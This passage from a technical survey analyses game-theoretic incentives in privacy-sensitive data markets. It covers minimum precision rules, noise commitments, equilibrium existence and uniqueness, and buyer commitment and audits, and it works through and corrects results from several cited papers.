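Who contributes can matter as well as how much they contribute. With linear costs, people outside the most informative experimental design contribute nothing, and everyone else contributes in the proportions a statistician would choose. This no longer holds when costs rise faster than linearly. Roussillon and colleagues computed the equilibrium for ten players whose data an analyst would use to fit a cubic curve. With costs of $\lambda^{1.2}$ or $\lambda^3$, players in the middle of the range provide the most precise data in equilibrium, although the ideal design puts no weight there.

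Ioannidis and Loiseau studied whether a different statistical method could induce people to share more. They proved that, at least within a restricted class of alternatives, weighting each report by its precision remains the best linear unbiased method even when people choose their noise. Roussillon and colleagues report that later work found exceptions, but the possible gain is a constant factor that doesn't grow with $n$.

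### Requiring a minimum

The analyst can get a more precise estimate by restricting what people are allowed to send. In *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*, Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau apply this to the simplest version of the game, where the analyst wants a population average. The analyst announces a minimum precision $\eta$, and each person either provides data with at least that precision or provides none.

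Without a minimum, each person stops where a little more precision would cost them as much as it brings them. With quadratic costs $c\lambda^2$ and $n$ identical people, that happens at

$$\lambda^*=\Big(\frac{1}{2cn^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

With a minimum, each person compares giving $\eta$ with giving nothing. Dropping out saves $c\eta^2$ but raises the variance from $1/n\eta$ to $1/(n-1)\eta$. People stay as long as the saving is no larger than the harm, so the highest minimum that everyone accepts is

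$$\eta^*=\Big(\frac{1}{cn(n-1)}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

For ten people with $c=1$, the two levels are 0.171 and 0.223. The table also shows what the formulas imply for higher minimums, where some people leave.

| Minimum precision | People who stay | Total precision | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each gives 0.171) | 10 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.223 | 10 | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
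| 0.30 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.63 |

The best minimum cuts the variance by 23 percent. It also lowers each participant's total cost from 0.61 to 0.50, because everyone else's extra precision is worth more to them than the privacy they give up. The group's optimum is 0.41, so the minimum achieves a little over half of the possible reduction.

An analyst can tell from the responses that the minimum is too high if people start to leave, or that it has no effect and can be raised if they give more than it requires. In this example, a minimum 12 percent too high does as much damage as one 12 percent too low, but the damage keeps growing as the minimum rises. At 0.40 the estimate is worse than with no minimum, whereas a minimum that is too low never does worse than none.

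For large groups, Chessa and colleagues show that the variance without a minimum is $k^{1/(k+1)}$ times the variance with the best minimum. This ratio is 1.26 for quadratic costs and never exceeds about 1.32, so a minimum removes at most a quarter of the variance in a large group. Setting a minimum doesn't change the slow rate at which the estimate improves as people join.

When people differ, Chessa and colleagues set the minimum at the highest level that the most privacy-conscious person will accept, and they conjecture that this gives the largest improvement. The conjecture fails when one person is far more sensitive than the rest. Suppose nine people have $c=1$ and a tenth has $c=100$. The highest minimum the tenth will accept is about 0.004, which leaves the variance near 0.61. A minimum of 0.24 makes the tenth person leave but cuts the variance to 0.46, so the analyst does better without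 them, at least if their data resemble everyone else's.

The paper's rule for how many people to recruit also needs correcting. When each recruit costs the analyst a fixed amount, the rule is to keep recruiting as long as each person's privacy cost at the best minimum is at least the recruitment cost. In the example with $c=1$ and a recruitment cost of 0.1, that means recruiting six people for a total cost of 1.12, but recruiting only two would cost 0.83. The rule does not account for the analyst's ability to set a higher minimum for each person when there are fewer people.

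### A city asks for traffic data

*Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces* (Wang, Yu and Yang, 2026) applies the same idea to companies. A city authority wants vehicle data to retime its traffic lights. It sends each mobility company, such as a ride-hailing firm, a limit on how far its noisy data may stray from the true data. Each company $k$ then decides whether to take part and, if so, what $\varepsilon_k$ to use, subject to a minimum set by the limit. There is no payment. A company's payoff is its benefit from smoother traffic minus a privacy cost of $\beta_k\varepsilon_k$.

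Better data from one company improves the traffic lights for all of them, so each has less reason to join when others already have. Two companies still reach a stable outcome, but three may not. In a numerical example from Wang and colleagues, company 3 shares alone at first, which makes it worthwhile for company 1 to join. Company 3 then leaves, company 2 joins, company 1 leaves, company 3 returns and company 2 leaves, so company 3 is sharing alone again. The example is flawed because a company that shares can lose when another one joins, which the main model rules out. It therefore shows only that declining incentives to join are not enough to guarantee a stable outcome.

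Two other results are more useful to a buyer. First, loosening the specification never reduces a company's gain from taking part. Second, if at least one company would gain by sharing alone, it is not an equilibrium for every company to refuse. A city can therefore start a collaboration by finding a specification that makes sharing alone worthwhile for one company.

Wang and colleagues simulated a road in Hangzhou with three intersections and two companies, each operating 20 percent of the vehicles. The companies added noise to the points at which their cars joined the queue at a red light, then shared them with the city, which used them to estimate traffic flows and set the signals. The city's payoff rose with both companies' $\varepsilon$, as long as they took part. Both shared when the city demanded moderately accurate data. When it demanded very accurate data, the loss of privacy outweighed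 the benefit of better signals, so both withdrew and the city got nothing. The city's best choice was a demand that both companies would still accept.

In the study's model, a larger $d$ means that the city tolerates more distortion, but in the discussion of the results a larger $d$ means a stricter demand. The study also computes the companies' choices rather than observing them. It cites private bus operators in Hong Kong that declined to share operating data with the government, but it doesn't establish how strict a request has to be before a company refuses.

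### Promising noise on the buyer's side

So far the buyer has used a privacy level to get more accurate data, but it may also gain by promising to make the data less accurate. Pawlick and Zhu (2016), in *A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data*, study a company that trains a model on its users' data. Users can defend themselves with tools such as TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides real searches among decoys. The company, called the learner, moves first and announces how much noise it will add to every user's data before looking at it. Each user then decides how much more noise to add, if any. The learner could keep its promise by adding the noise inside secure hardware or by collecting data in less detail.

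A user's own noise protects only that user, while the harm to accuracy is spread over everyone. Users who add noise therefore add a lot. But installing and learning the software takes the same effort however much noise they choose, so a user who already has enough protection won't add any.

Suppose a user's privacy loss is $100/(1+s)$ when the total noise has standard deviation $s$. They also lose accuracy worth half the variance of the noise they add themselves. If the learner promises no noise, the user adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, or a variance of 16. If the learner promises a little noise, the user tops up the total variance to 16, the same as with no promise. Once the promised noise passes a certain threshold, topping up is no longer worth the flat cost of adding noise, and the user adds none.

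| User's flat cost | Noise the learner must promise (standard deviation) | Variance left in the data | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

If each unit of variance costs the learner 1 and setting up the protection costs it 14, the learner gains from the promise when the user cost is 20 or 30, but not when it is 10. Pawlick and Zhu found the same pattern at these three user costs when they solved their more detailed model numerically. The more it costs users to protect themselves, the less protection the learner has to promise.

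The result depends on the other parameters, which the paper keeps fixed, and the paper doesn't claim that it holds in general. The learner's objective also includes part of the users' privacy losses. That matters because a successful promise leaves users with less protection than they would have chosen. In the first row of the table, users accept noise with a standard deviation of 1.74 instead of 4.

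In that model, no user's best choice depends on what the others do. *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) changes the payoffs so that each user's best choice depends on the others' choices. The benefit users get from accuracy now ranges from a maximum down to zero. If everyone else adds heavy noise, the model is already worthless, so a user who does the same loses no accuracy. Noise can therefore spread through the whole group, and each user ends up adding either none or as much as possible.

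Let $P$ be a user's greatest possible privacy loss, $C$ the flat cost of adding noise and $A_u$ the value to the user of an accurate model. If $P-C<A_u$, users send clean data and the learner promises nothing. If $P-C>A_u$, users add noise unless the learner protects them. The learner then either promises just enough noise to stop them or gives up and earns nothing. According to Pawlick and Zhu, the promise pays when

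$$\frac{1}{r^2N}<\ln\frac{A_L}{C_L}\cdot\ln\frac{P}{P-C},$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $r$ is a training constant that discourages overfitting, $A_L$ is the value of an accurate model to the learner and $C_L$ is the learner's cost of adding noise. More users make a promise more attractive, because noise averages out over a larger group. So does a more valuable model, since the learner has more to lose if users start adding noise.

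The last logarithm should be squared. In the paper's model, privacy loss depends on one over the standard deviation of the noise, but the formula for the necessary promise uses the result as a variance. Suppose $P=10$, $C=2$ and $A_u=1$. The formula then gives a promise with a standard deviation of 2.1. A user who sends clean data loses 3.8 in privacy, while a user who adds noise loses at most 3, so users would still add noise. With $r=0.1$ and a model worth ten times the learner's cost, the paper's condition implies that a promise is worthwhile with 195 users, but the corrected condition requires about 870.

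Two assumptions probably make the spread of noise more dramatic than it would be in practice. Users can add unlimited noise, and the learner gives every user's data the same weight, so a single user can ruin the model. If the learner weighted data by precision, one noisy user would have little effect. But Pawlick and Zhu are optimistic about moderately sensitive users, for whom there are two equilibria, one where everyone submits clean data and one where everyone adds noise. They assume that the group settles on the clean equilibrium because users prefer it, but users who expect the others to add noise would add it too.

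### Choosing not to look

A leader can go further and commit to ignoring data altogether. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can be profitable in a pricing game. A shop sells an item to shoppers with either a high or a low valuation, and it may look at a signal, such as past purchases, that reveals which they have. Shoppers with a high valuation can disguise it, for instance by buying cheaper goods than they would like, but this has a downside for them and for the shop.

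In the paper's simulations, half the shoppers value the item at 15 and half at 5, and a disguise costs the shopper and the shop 5 each. A shop that never looks charges 15, sells to half the shoppers and earns an average of 7.50 per shopper. A shop that always looks tries to charge each shopper their full valuation, but half of the high-value shoppers disguise themselves, so it earns 6.25 per shopper.

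The shop does best by committing to look half the time. A disguise would then have a one-half chance of saving a high-value shopper 10, which is worth no more than the 5 it costs, so nobody uses one and the shop earns 8.75. In general, the best probability of looking is the cost of the disguise divided by the gap between the two valuations.

The shop's commitment doesn't help its customers in this example. High-value shoppers gain nothing when the shop looks half the time or never, and they do better when it always looks and they can disguise themselves. Nobody buys data in this game, so it is only an analogy for data purchases, but the leader has the same incentive as in Pawlick and Zhu's model to limit what it learns so that the followers stop distorting their data.

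Shoppers also have to believe the commitment, because once they stop hiding, the shop would earn more by looking at their data every time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the shop could get its signals through a data broker, which would publish the share of shoppers whose data the shop requests.

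## Checking that an equilibrium exists and is unique

Every solution so far relies on the suppliers having exactly one equilibrium after each offer, but they had four in the two-clinic game with a pool of exactly $8,000. A buyer can check for such problems in two steps, first among the suppliers and then in its own choice of offer.

### The suppliers' stage

An equilibrium exists if three conditions hold:

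1. Each supplier's possible budgets form a compact, convex set. For a single number, this means an interval that includes both of its ends, such as 0 to 0.3.
2. Each payoff is continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's budget changes it only a little.
3. Each payoff is quasi-concave in the supplier's own budget. For a single number, this means that the payoff never falls and then rises again as the budget grows.

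The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* asks students to prove, guarantees an equilibrium if each supplier chooses its budget from a closed, bounded interval, its payoff is continuous in all suppliers' budgets, and its payoff is quasi-concave in its own budget. The first two conditions ensure that every supplier has a best response, and the third ensures that its best responses have no gaps between them. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees budgets at which every supplier responds optimally to the others. A posted price with quadratic costs meets all three conditions once each budget has an upper limit.

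The second condition is easy to overlook. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, recounts a 1958 example by Sion in which two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 wins by picking 0 if player 2's number is at most ½, or by picking 1 if it is above ½, and player 2 wins otherwise. Both payoffs are quasi-concave, but each player always has a winning reply to the other, so there is no equilibrium.

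The reward pool also breaks the second condition, because a supplier who sells even a tiny budget earns the whole pool when nobody else sells. Reny reviews weaker conditions that still guarantee an equilibrium. One is better-reply security, which roughly requires that, away from equilibrium, some player can improve on its payoff even if the others shift their choices slightly. The reward pool meets this condition. When all budgets are close to zero, the payments still add up to $R$, so with two or more suppliers, at least one receives no more than half. That supplier can sell a small budget that is much larger than its rivals' and collect nearly all of $R$.

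For uniqueness, the standard condition comes from Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Take any two different lists of budgets, $x$ and $y$. There must be fixed positive weights $w_i$ for which

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)\Big(\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial\rho_i}(x)-\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial\rho_i}(y)\Big)<0 .$$

The uniqueness condition requires $\sum_i w_i(x_i-y_i)\left(\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(x)-\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}(y)\right)$ to be negative for any two different budget profiles $x$ and $y$, where $u_i$ is supplier $i$'s payoff. Suppose both profiles were equilibria. A supplier whose budget lies inside its range in both has zero marginal payoff in both, so it adds nothing to the sum. A supplier at an end of its range in either one adds zero or a positive amount. The sum therefore can't be negative, so the condition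 rules out two equilibria. With a posted price and quadratic costs, each supplier contributes $-2c_iw_i(x_i-y_i)^2$ and the condition holds. The condition is stronger than strict concavity of each payoff in the supplier's own budget, as lecture slides from the University of Pisa note.

A strictly concave potential function also gives uniqueness. Ioannidis and Loiseau's regression game uses a strictly convex function instead, because people in that game minimise costs.

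Rosen's condition fails for the reward pool if a supplier may sell nothing. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) studies bidders who share a network resource in proportion to their bids, a model that includes the pool with linear costs. It shows that the usual second-derivative test for the condition fails with two players, but leaves open whether the condition itself holds. Budgets of (1, 0) and (2, 0) are a counterexample. The lone seller collects the whole pool in both cases, so its marginal payoff is the same, and the sum that the condition requires to be positive is zero.

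Altman and colleagues repair the argument by multiplying each marginal payoff by the total budget and comparing shares instead of budgets. Their existence proof has a gap because it relies on Rosen's theorem, which requires continuous payoffs, but better-reply security fills that gap.

With linear costs there is a shorter proof of both facts. If the total budget is $P$, a supplier's stopping condition gives it a share of $1-\nu_iP/R$, or zero if that is negative. The shares must add up to one:

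$$\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\nu_iP}{R}\Big)=1 .$$

At $P=0$, the left side equals the number of suppliers, and it falls steadily to zero as $P$ grows. So with two or more suppliers, it equals one at exactly one value of $P$. For a pool of 10 and unit costs of 1, 1 and 1.5, that value is 5.71, as found earlier.

### The buyer's stage

Uniqueness among the suppliers also helps the buyer. When payoffs are continuous and budgets are bounded, the limit of a sequence of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. So if every offer leads to exactly one equilibrium, the suppliers' budgets change continuously with the offer. The buyer then needs to check two more things:

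1. Its offers lie in a closed, bounded range. A continuous payoff always reaches its maximum on such a range, so a best offer exists.
2. Its payoff, with the suppliers' responses substituted in, has a single peak. Otherwise several offers may be equally good.

A price can be any positive number, but the buyer can usually rule out the extremes. In the three-clinic example, a price of 2 cost the buyer 24 in total. Payments alone would exceed 24 at any price above 3.46, and the error loss alone would exceed 24 at any price below 1.33. The best price must lie between 1.33 and 3.46, and there is only one because the second derivative found earlier is positive.

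### When an offer leads to several equilibria

If an offer leaves suppliers with more than one equilibrium, the buyer's payoff depends on which one they settle on. The optimistic version of the game assumes the one that is best for the buyer, and the pessimistic version assumes the worst. With $E(r)$ as the set of supplier equilibria after offer $r$, the two values are

$$\max_r\,\max_{\rho\in E(r)}U_b(r,\rho)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_r\,\min_{\rho\in E(r)}U_b(r,\rho).$$

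The second has "sup" instead of "max" because the buyer may be able to get arbitrarily close to the value without reaching it. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, point out that using the two versions doesn't require believing that the followers would really coordinate for or against the leader. The two versions give the range of payoffs the leader could face.

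That range can be wide. In one game from Coniglio and colleagues, the leader randomises between two actions before two followers respond. If the leader's probabilities are exactly 50–50, the followers have two equilibria, worth 200 and 50.5 to the leader (with the game's free parameter set to 100). At any other probabilities, only the equilibrium with the lower payoff remains, and the most the leader can get is 100, by always playing the second action. An optimistic leader who aims for 50–50 and misses slightly gets about 50, half of what the cautious strategy earns. Coniglio and colleagues prove that the gap between the optimistic and cautious payoffs and the loss from slightly missing the optimistic strategy can both be arbitrarily large.

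The pessimistic solution is also harder to compute than the optimistic one. When followers don't randomise, Coniglio and colleagues' method finds the optimistic solution in polynomial time. The pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers, and with three or more it can't be even roughly approximated in polynomial time unless P = NP. An earlier study, *Methods for finding leader--follower equilibria with multiple followers* (2017), offered exact methods for the optimistic case but only a heuristic for the pessimistic one. These results are for games given as payoff tables, so the problem may be much easier for a buyer whose suppliers' payoffs follow simple formulas.

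Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games*, give existence results for both the optimistic and pessimistic versions. Their followers can have several objectives, with ordinary single-objective payoffs as a special case. An optimistic solution exists if the set of offers is compact, the payoffs vary continuously with the offer, and at least one offer leads to an equilibrium. The pessimistic result also requires that when offers approach a given offer, each equilibrium at that offer is the limit of equilibria at the offers approaching it. This rules out a bad equilibrium that appears only at the limit.

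### No lowest acceptable price

Suppose one supplier can sell up to one unit of budget at a privacy cost of 1 per unit, and refuses to sell when it is indifferent. The unit is worth 3 to the buyer. At a price of 1.10 the buyer gains 1.90, and at 1.01 it gains 1.99. At a price of 1 the supplier refuses and the buyer gains nothing. Like the firm in the two-clinic game, the buyer has no best offer, because at any price above 1 it can do better by offering slightly less.

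The supplier's payoff meets all three existence conditions here, but at a price of 1 every budget from 0 to 1 is a best response, and the supplier picks the worst one for the buyer. Deepan and colleagues use essentially the same example, with the buyer's markup over cost as the offer. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) gives another example, in which the leader's cost falls towards 1 as the leader shifts probability to one resource, then jumps to 2 when the follower becomes indifferent.

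This failure is harmless because the optimistic value and the pessimistic limit are both 2, so the buyer can offer a cent above cost and lose only that cent. Deepan and colleagues also prove that such sudden changes are exceptional among all possible games, in a topological sense. But a buyer who minimises its payments will run into them, because the cheapest acceptable offer leaves the supplier indifferent.

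### Payment only if both supply

Suppose the buyer needs data from two suppliers, each of which spends 1 to supply it, and pays each of them 3 only if both supply. If both supply, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 1. Both supplying is an equilibrium, but so is neither supplying, and raising the payment to 30 would not remove the second equilibrium.

If the two data sets are worth 10 together and nothing apart, the optimistic solution is to offer each supplier 1, paid only if both supply, which leaves the buyer 8. The pessimistic value of this kind of offer is 0 at any payment, so the buyer has to change the terms. It can promise the first supplier slightly more than 1 for its data, whether or not the second supplies. The first then always supplies, and the second follows for slightly more than 1. Both supplying is the only equilibrium, and the buyer keeps almost 8.

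Smooth, concave payoffs do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose two suppliers choose privacy budgets $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, and each receives a payment of $3xy$ and bears a privacy cost equal to the square of its own budget. Each payoff is strictly concave in the supplier's own budget, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria. From (0, 0), both suppliers would gain by raising their budgets together, but neither gains by doing so alone. The game has a potential function, $3xy-x^2-y^2$, whose only maximum is at (1, 1). Altman and colleagues remark that a potential with a unique optimum gives a unique equilibrium, but this example shows that the potential must also be concave.

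Checking Rosen's condition reveals the problem, because the sum for (1, 1) and (0, 0) is positive whatever the weights. If the payment were $xy$ instead of $3xy$, the condition would hold and the equilibrium would be unique, but neither supplier would sell anything in it.

### A flat cost of adding noise

Suppose a supplier chooses the precision $x$ of its data, from $x=0$ (no data) to $x=1$ (clean data), at a privacy cost of $2x^2$. A supplier who adds noise ($0 < x < 1$) also pays a fixed 0.125 for software. The buyer pays $p$ per unit of $x$.

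| Price | Supplier's best response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Refuse ($x=0$) |
| Between 1 and 3 | Add noise ($x=p/4$, so from 0.25 to 0.75) |
| Above 3 | Send clean data ($x=1$) |

The supplier's response jumps at prices of 1 and 3. At a price of 2, its payoff is 0 if it refuses and about −0.125 if it supplies a very small amount of data. The payoff then rises to 0.375 at $x=0.5$, falls again, and jumps back up to 0 for clean data, so it is neither continuous nor quasi-concave. Pawlick and Zhu's learner also relies on the jump to clean data when it promises just enough noise to stop users from adding their own.

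If each unit of $x$ is worth 10 to the buyer, its payoff is 5.25 just below a price of 3 and 7 just above it. The best price is therefore at a jump, and whether it exists depends again on how the supplier breaks a tie. A buyer facing jumps should find the best offer on each stretch between them and compare the results. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) divide a leader's strategies in this way into regions where every follower's response stays the same. The leader's payoff is linear within a region but can jump at its edge, and they assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour. If followers don't affect one another and the number of leader actions is fixed, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of followers.

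When suppliers affect one another, a flat cost of joining can leave the game with no equilibrium. Suppose two suppliers, each with a unit cost of 1, are deciding whether to join a reward pool of 4, and joining costs each a flat 1.5.

- If both join, each sells a budget of 1, receives 2 and loses 0.5 overall, so each would rather leave.
- If one joins alone, it collects the whole pool and always prefers to sell a smaller budget. Requiring a minimum budget of 0.01 does not help, because the other supplier could then join with a budget of 0.19 and gain about 2.1.
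- If neither joins, either could gain almost 2.5 by joining.

There is no equilibrium in which both suppliers choose a budget with certainty. If the suppliers choose from a finite list of budgets, an equilibrium in which they choose at random still exists, but the buyer then can't tell in advance how much data it will get. A pool above 6 solves the problem, because each supplier's share then covers its flat cost.

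### Share's proof

Bi and colleagues argue that Share has a unique equilibrium because the strategies form a convex, compact set and the profit functions are concave. The buyer's and the broker's profits are concave in their own prices, but the suppliers' profits are not concave in fidelity.

In Share, a supplier's profit depends only on its quality $q_i$ (records sold times their fidelity $\tau_i$). Near zero fidelity, $q_i$ grows with the square of $\tau_i$, because a supplier with higher fidelity sells more records as well as better ones, so its profit curves upward at first. Suppose two suppliers with equal weights share an order for 10 records at a data price of 2. If the first has a cost of $0.5q^2$ and the second has a fidelity of 0.5, the first supplier's profit curves upward until its fidelity reaches about 0.19 and peaks at about 0.43. Bi and colleagues state that the second derivative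 of profit is negative, which is true at the peak but not everywhere.

The quantity rule is also undefined when every supplier offers zero fidelity, because it then divides zero by zero.

Both gaps can be closed. Quality rises with a supplier's own fidelity, and profit rises and then falls as quality grows, so profit is quasi-concave in fidelity. A supplier can sell at most $N$ records, so its quality is at most $N\tau_i$ and goes to zero as all fidelities do. Defining quality as zero when all fidelities are zero makes every profit continuous, whatever number of records the rule assigns. The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem then guarantees an equilibrium. Fidelities cannot all be zero in that equilibrium, because a supplier who alone offered a little fidelity would sell all $N$ records at a profit.

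Uniqueness follows from one equation, as in the reward pool. Let $T=\sum_i\omega_i\tau_i$ be the weighted total of fidelities. In equilibrium, each supplier delivers its preferred quality $p_d/2c_i$ or, if it can't reach that, sends clean data:

$$\tau_i=\min\Big(1,\;\sqrt{\frac{p_d\,T}{2c_iN\omega_i}}\Big).$$

The weighted sum of the fidelities must equal $T$. That sum divided by $T$ falls steadily from infinity to zero as $T$ grows, so it equals one at exactly one value of $T$. Bi and colleagues' theorem is therefore right about the suppliers, although its proof is wrong.

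If the limit of 1 binds for some supplier, total quality no longer rises in proportion to the price, and the broker's best price need not be half of what the buyer pays. This is very unlikely in the power-plant experiment. With equal weights, the limit would bind only for a supplier whose privacy sensitivity is below about 0.000006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Numerical checks

When the algebra is too hard, a buyer can test a proposed equilibrium by computer. One test is to start from many different sets of budgets, let suppliers adjust repeatedly, and see where they end up. If they end up at different points, the equilibrium is not unique. If Rosen's condition holds, suppliers who gradually move their budgets in the direction that raises their own payoffs reach the unique equilibrium from any starting point.

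Without that condition, the test can mislead in both directions. In the game with payments of $3xy$, a supplier's best response to $y$ is $1.5y$, up to a maximum of 1. Every start in which both suppliers sell something ends at (1, 1), so a thousand random starts would miss the equilibrium at (0, 0). Real suppliers who start out selling nothing would keep selling nothing.

The reward pool has the opposite problem, because best-response updates can fail to settle even when a unique equilibrium exists. Suppose ten suppliers have unit costs of 1 and share a pool of 10, so the unique equilibrium is a budget of 0.9 each. If all ten start at 1 and repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time, their budgets go to 0.49, then 2.24, then 0, where the next best response is undefined. With five or more identical suppliers, simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium even when they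 start close to it. Updating one supplier at a time does reach the equilibrium here.

Another test is to look for profitable deviations. To test a supplier's choice, the buyer fixes everyone else's privacy budget and searches the supplier's whole range for a higher payoff. Testing the buyer's own offer requires letting the suppliers respond anew to each alternative. Bi and colleagues describe varying the buyer's price with everyone else's strategy fixed, but if they had done that, the buyer would always gain by paying less for the same data. Their plots show the suppliers' profit rising with the buyer's price, so the suppliers must have responded.

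A grid search can miss a profitable deviation at a single point. In the flat-cost example at a price of 3.2, the best noisy choice earns 1.155 and clean data earns 1.2, but a grid that stops at 0.99 would miss this gain. Ignoring small gains can also cause errors. With a unit cost of 1 and a price of 1.001, a supplier who sells nothing could gain only 0.001 by selling a full unit. A test that ignores gains below 0.01 would accept "sell nothing" as an equilibrium, although the supplier's best response is to sell everything.

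The buyer should also test the boundaries, including zero and maximum budgets and the smallest and largest offers, because slopes are unreliable there. In Share, a supplier's profit has zero slope at zero fidelity whenever some rival offers data. A solver that starts there and follows the slope won't move, even though a small increase in fidelity would raise the supplier's profit.

Programmers often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, but this can create an equilibrium that isn't in the game. For example, a lone supplier facing a payment pool of 10 has no best budget, but with a constant of 0.000001 and a unit cost of 1, the computed best budget is about 0.003. Making the constant a hundred times smaller cuts that budget to a tenth, whereas a real equilibrium would barely change.

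## When moving first helps or hurts the buyer

In most of the games so far, the buyer announces its offer before the suppliers choose. We can see how moving first affects the buyer by comparing this with a simultaneous game that has the same options and payoffs, where the buyer picks an offer $r$ while the suppliers pick their budgets $\rho$.

### What a leader can always match

If every offer leads to exactly one equilibrium among the suppliers, $\rho^e(r)$ as before, then a buyer who moves first does at least as well as in any pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) of the simultaneous game.

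To prove it, take any such equilibrium $(r^N,\rho^N)$. No supplier gains by changing its budget alone while the offer is $r^N$, so $\rho^N$ is an equilibrium among the suppliers after that offer. There is only one, so $\rho^e(r^N)=\rho^N$, and therefore

$$\max_r\,U_b(r,\rho^e(r))\;\ge\;U_b(r^N,\rho^e(r^N))\;=\;U_b(r^N,\rho^N).$$

The leader can announce $r^N$ and get what it would have had anyway, and its best offer can only improve on that.

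The equality requires the suppliers to have a unique equilibrium after $r^N$, because otherwise they might settle on a different one. It also requires them to see the offer correctly and believe that the buyer will stick to it. The inequality requires $r^N$ to be one of the offers the leader can make. A buyer with no best offer can still announce $r^N$, so it also loses nothing by leading.

When $r^N$ is not at the edge of the buyer's range, it is also easy to see when leading brings a strict gain. A small change in the offer then has no direct effect on the buyer's payoff, since $r^N$ was already its best reply to $\rho^N$. What remains is the effect through the suppliers:

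$$\frac{dU_b}{dr}=\sum_i\frac{\partial U_b}{\partial\rho_i}\cdot\frac{d\rho^e_i}{dr}.$$

If this is not zero, the leader can do better than $r^N$ by moving its offer a little in the right direction.

How much the leader gains depends on what it can commit to. In the three-clinic example, the firm's total cost was 24 with a posted price and 19.05 with personal offers, and the firm led in both cases.

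### A buyer who can't make a binding promise

With a posted price $p$ and a total budget $P$, the buyer's payoff is $-A/P-pP$. In the simultaneous game the buyer takes $P$ as given, so the price affects only how much the buyer pays, and the best price is zero. At that price suppliers sell nothing, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of zero and no data. A reward pool fails for the same reason.

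Announcing the price first doesn't help if the buyer can go back on its word once it has the data. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

In the three-clinic example, the error formula makes the loss infinite when there is no data. Suppose instead that the firm can abandon the model at a loss of 40 thousand dollars. If it can't make a binding promise, it loses 40 thousand and the clinics gain nothing. If it can, it posts a price of 2, its cost falls by 16 thousand to 24 thousand, and the clinics together gain 4 thousand.

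A contract or an escrow account can provide the commitment. Paying in advance, as Hu and Gong's server does, also protects the suppliers, but they can then add more noise than they agreed to.

### One audit for two suppliers

Sometimes the buyer does best by committing to a randomized strategy. Suppose the buyer has agreed on privacy budgets with two suppliers, A and B, and can audit only one of them. A supplier who cheats by adding extra noise gains 1 if the buyer misses it and loses 4 if the buyer catches it. The buyer loses 10 each time a supplier cheats undetected, and an audit always detects cheating.

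If the buyer announces that it will audit supplier A, A stays honest, B cheats, and the buyer loses 10. If it announces that it will choose which one to audit by tossing a fair coin, a supplier that cheats expects a payoff of $\tfrac12\times1-\tfrac12\times4=-1.5$, so both stay honest.

| Chance of auditing A, B | A's gain from cheating | B's gain from cheating | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
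| 100%, 0% | −4 | 1 | 10 |
| 90%, 10% | −3.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 50%, 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

A supplier audited with probability $q$ expects to gain $(1-q)-4q=1-5q$ by cheating, so any audit probability above 20 percent deters cheating. One audit can therefore deter four suppliers if each has a 25 percent chance of being audited. If the penalty were 19 instead of 4, one audit could deter nineteen suppliers.

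Announcing which supplier it will audit leaves the buyer worse off than moving simultaneously. The simultaneous game has no pure equilibrium, because if the buyer is certain to audit A, B has a reason to cheat, and then the buyer would rather audit B. But it has equilibria in which the buyer chooses at random, auditing each supplier with at least a 20 percent chance, and both stay honest. The buyer loses nothing in any of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only pure equilibria, but it shows that a leader should be able to commit to a random choice as well as to a single action.

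In this version, the buyer doesn't need to commit to the coin toss in advance. If both suppliers are honest, the buyer doesn't care which one it audits, so it is willing to toss the coin. If an audit costs something, say 1, the buyer does need to commit. Otherwise, a buyer who expects honesty would skip the audit, and the suppliers would anticipate that.

In the simultaneous game with this cost, each supplier cheats with some probability $x$. The buyer's expected loss is $20x$ without an audit and $1+10x$ when it audits one supplier. These are equal at $x=0.1$, so in equilibrium each supplier cheats 10 percent of the time, the buyer audits each supplier 20 percent of the time, and the buyer's expected loss is 2. If the buyer can commit to auditing each supplier slightly more than 20 percent of the time, the suppliers stop cheating and the buyer loses only about 0.4, all in audit costs. The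 suppliers do no worse, since their expected gain from cheating was already zero.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a general result of this kind for one leader and one follower, where the players can commit to lotteries. When the follower is indifferent between several replies, the leader has a range of possible payoffs. As a set, these payoffs are at least as high as the leader's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game and in its correlated equilibria, where a shared signal coordinates the players.

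### When the suppliers have two answers

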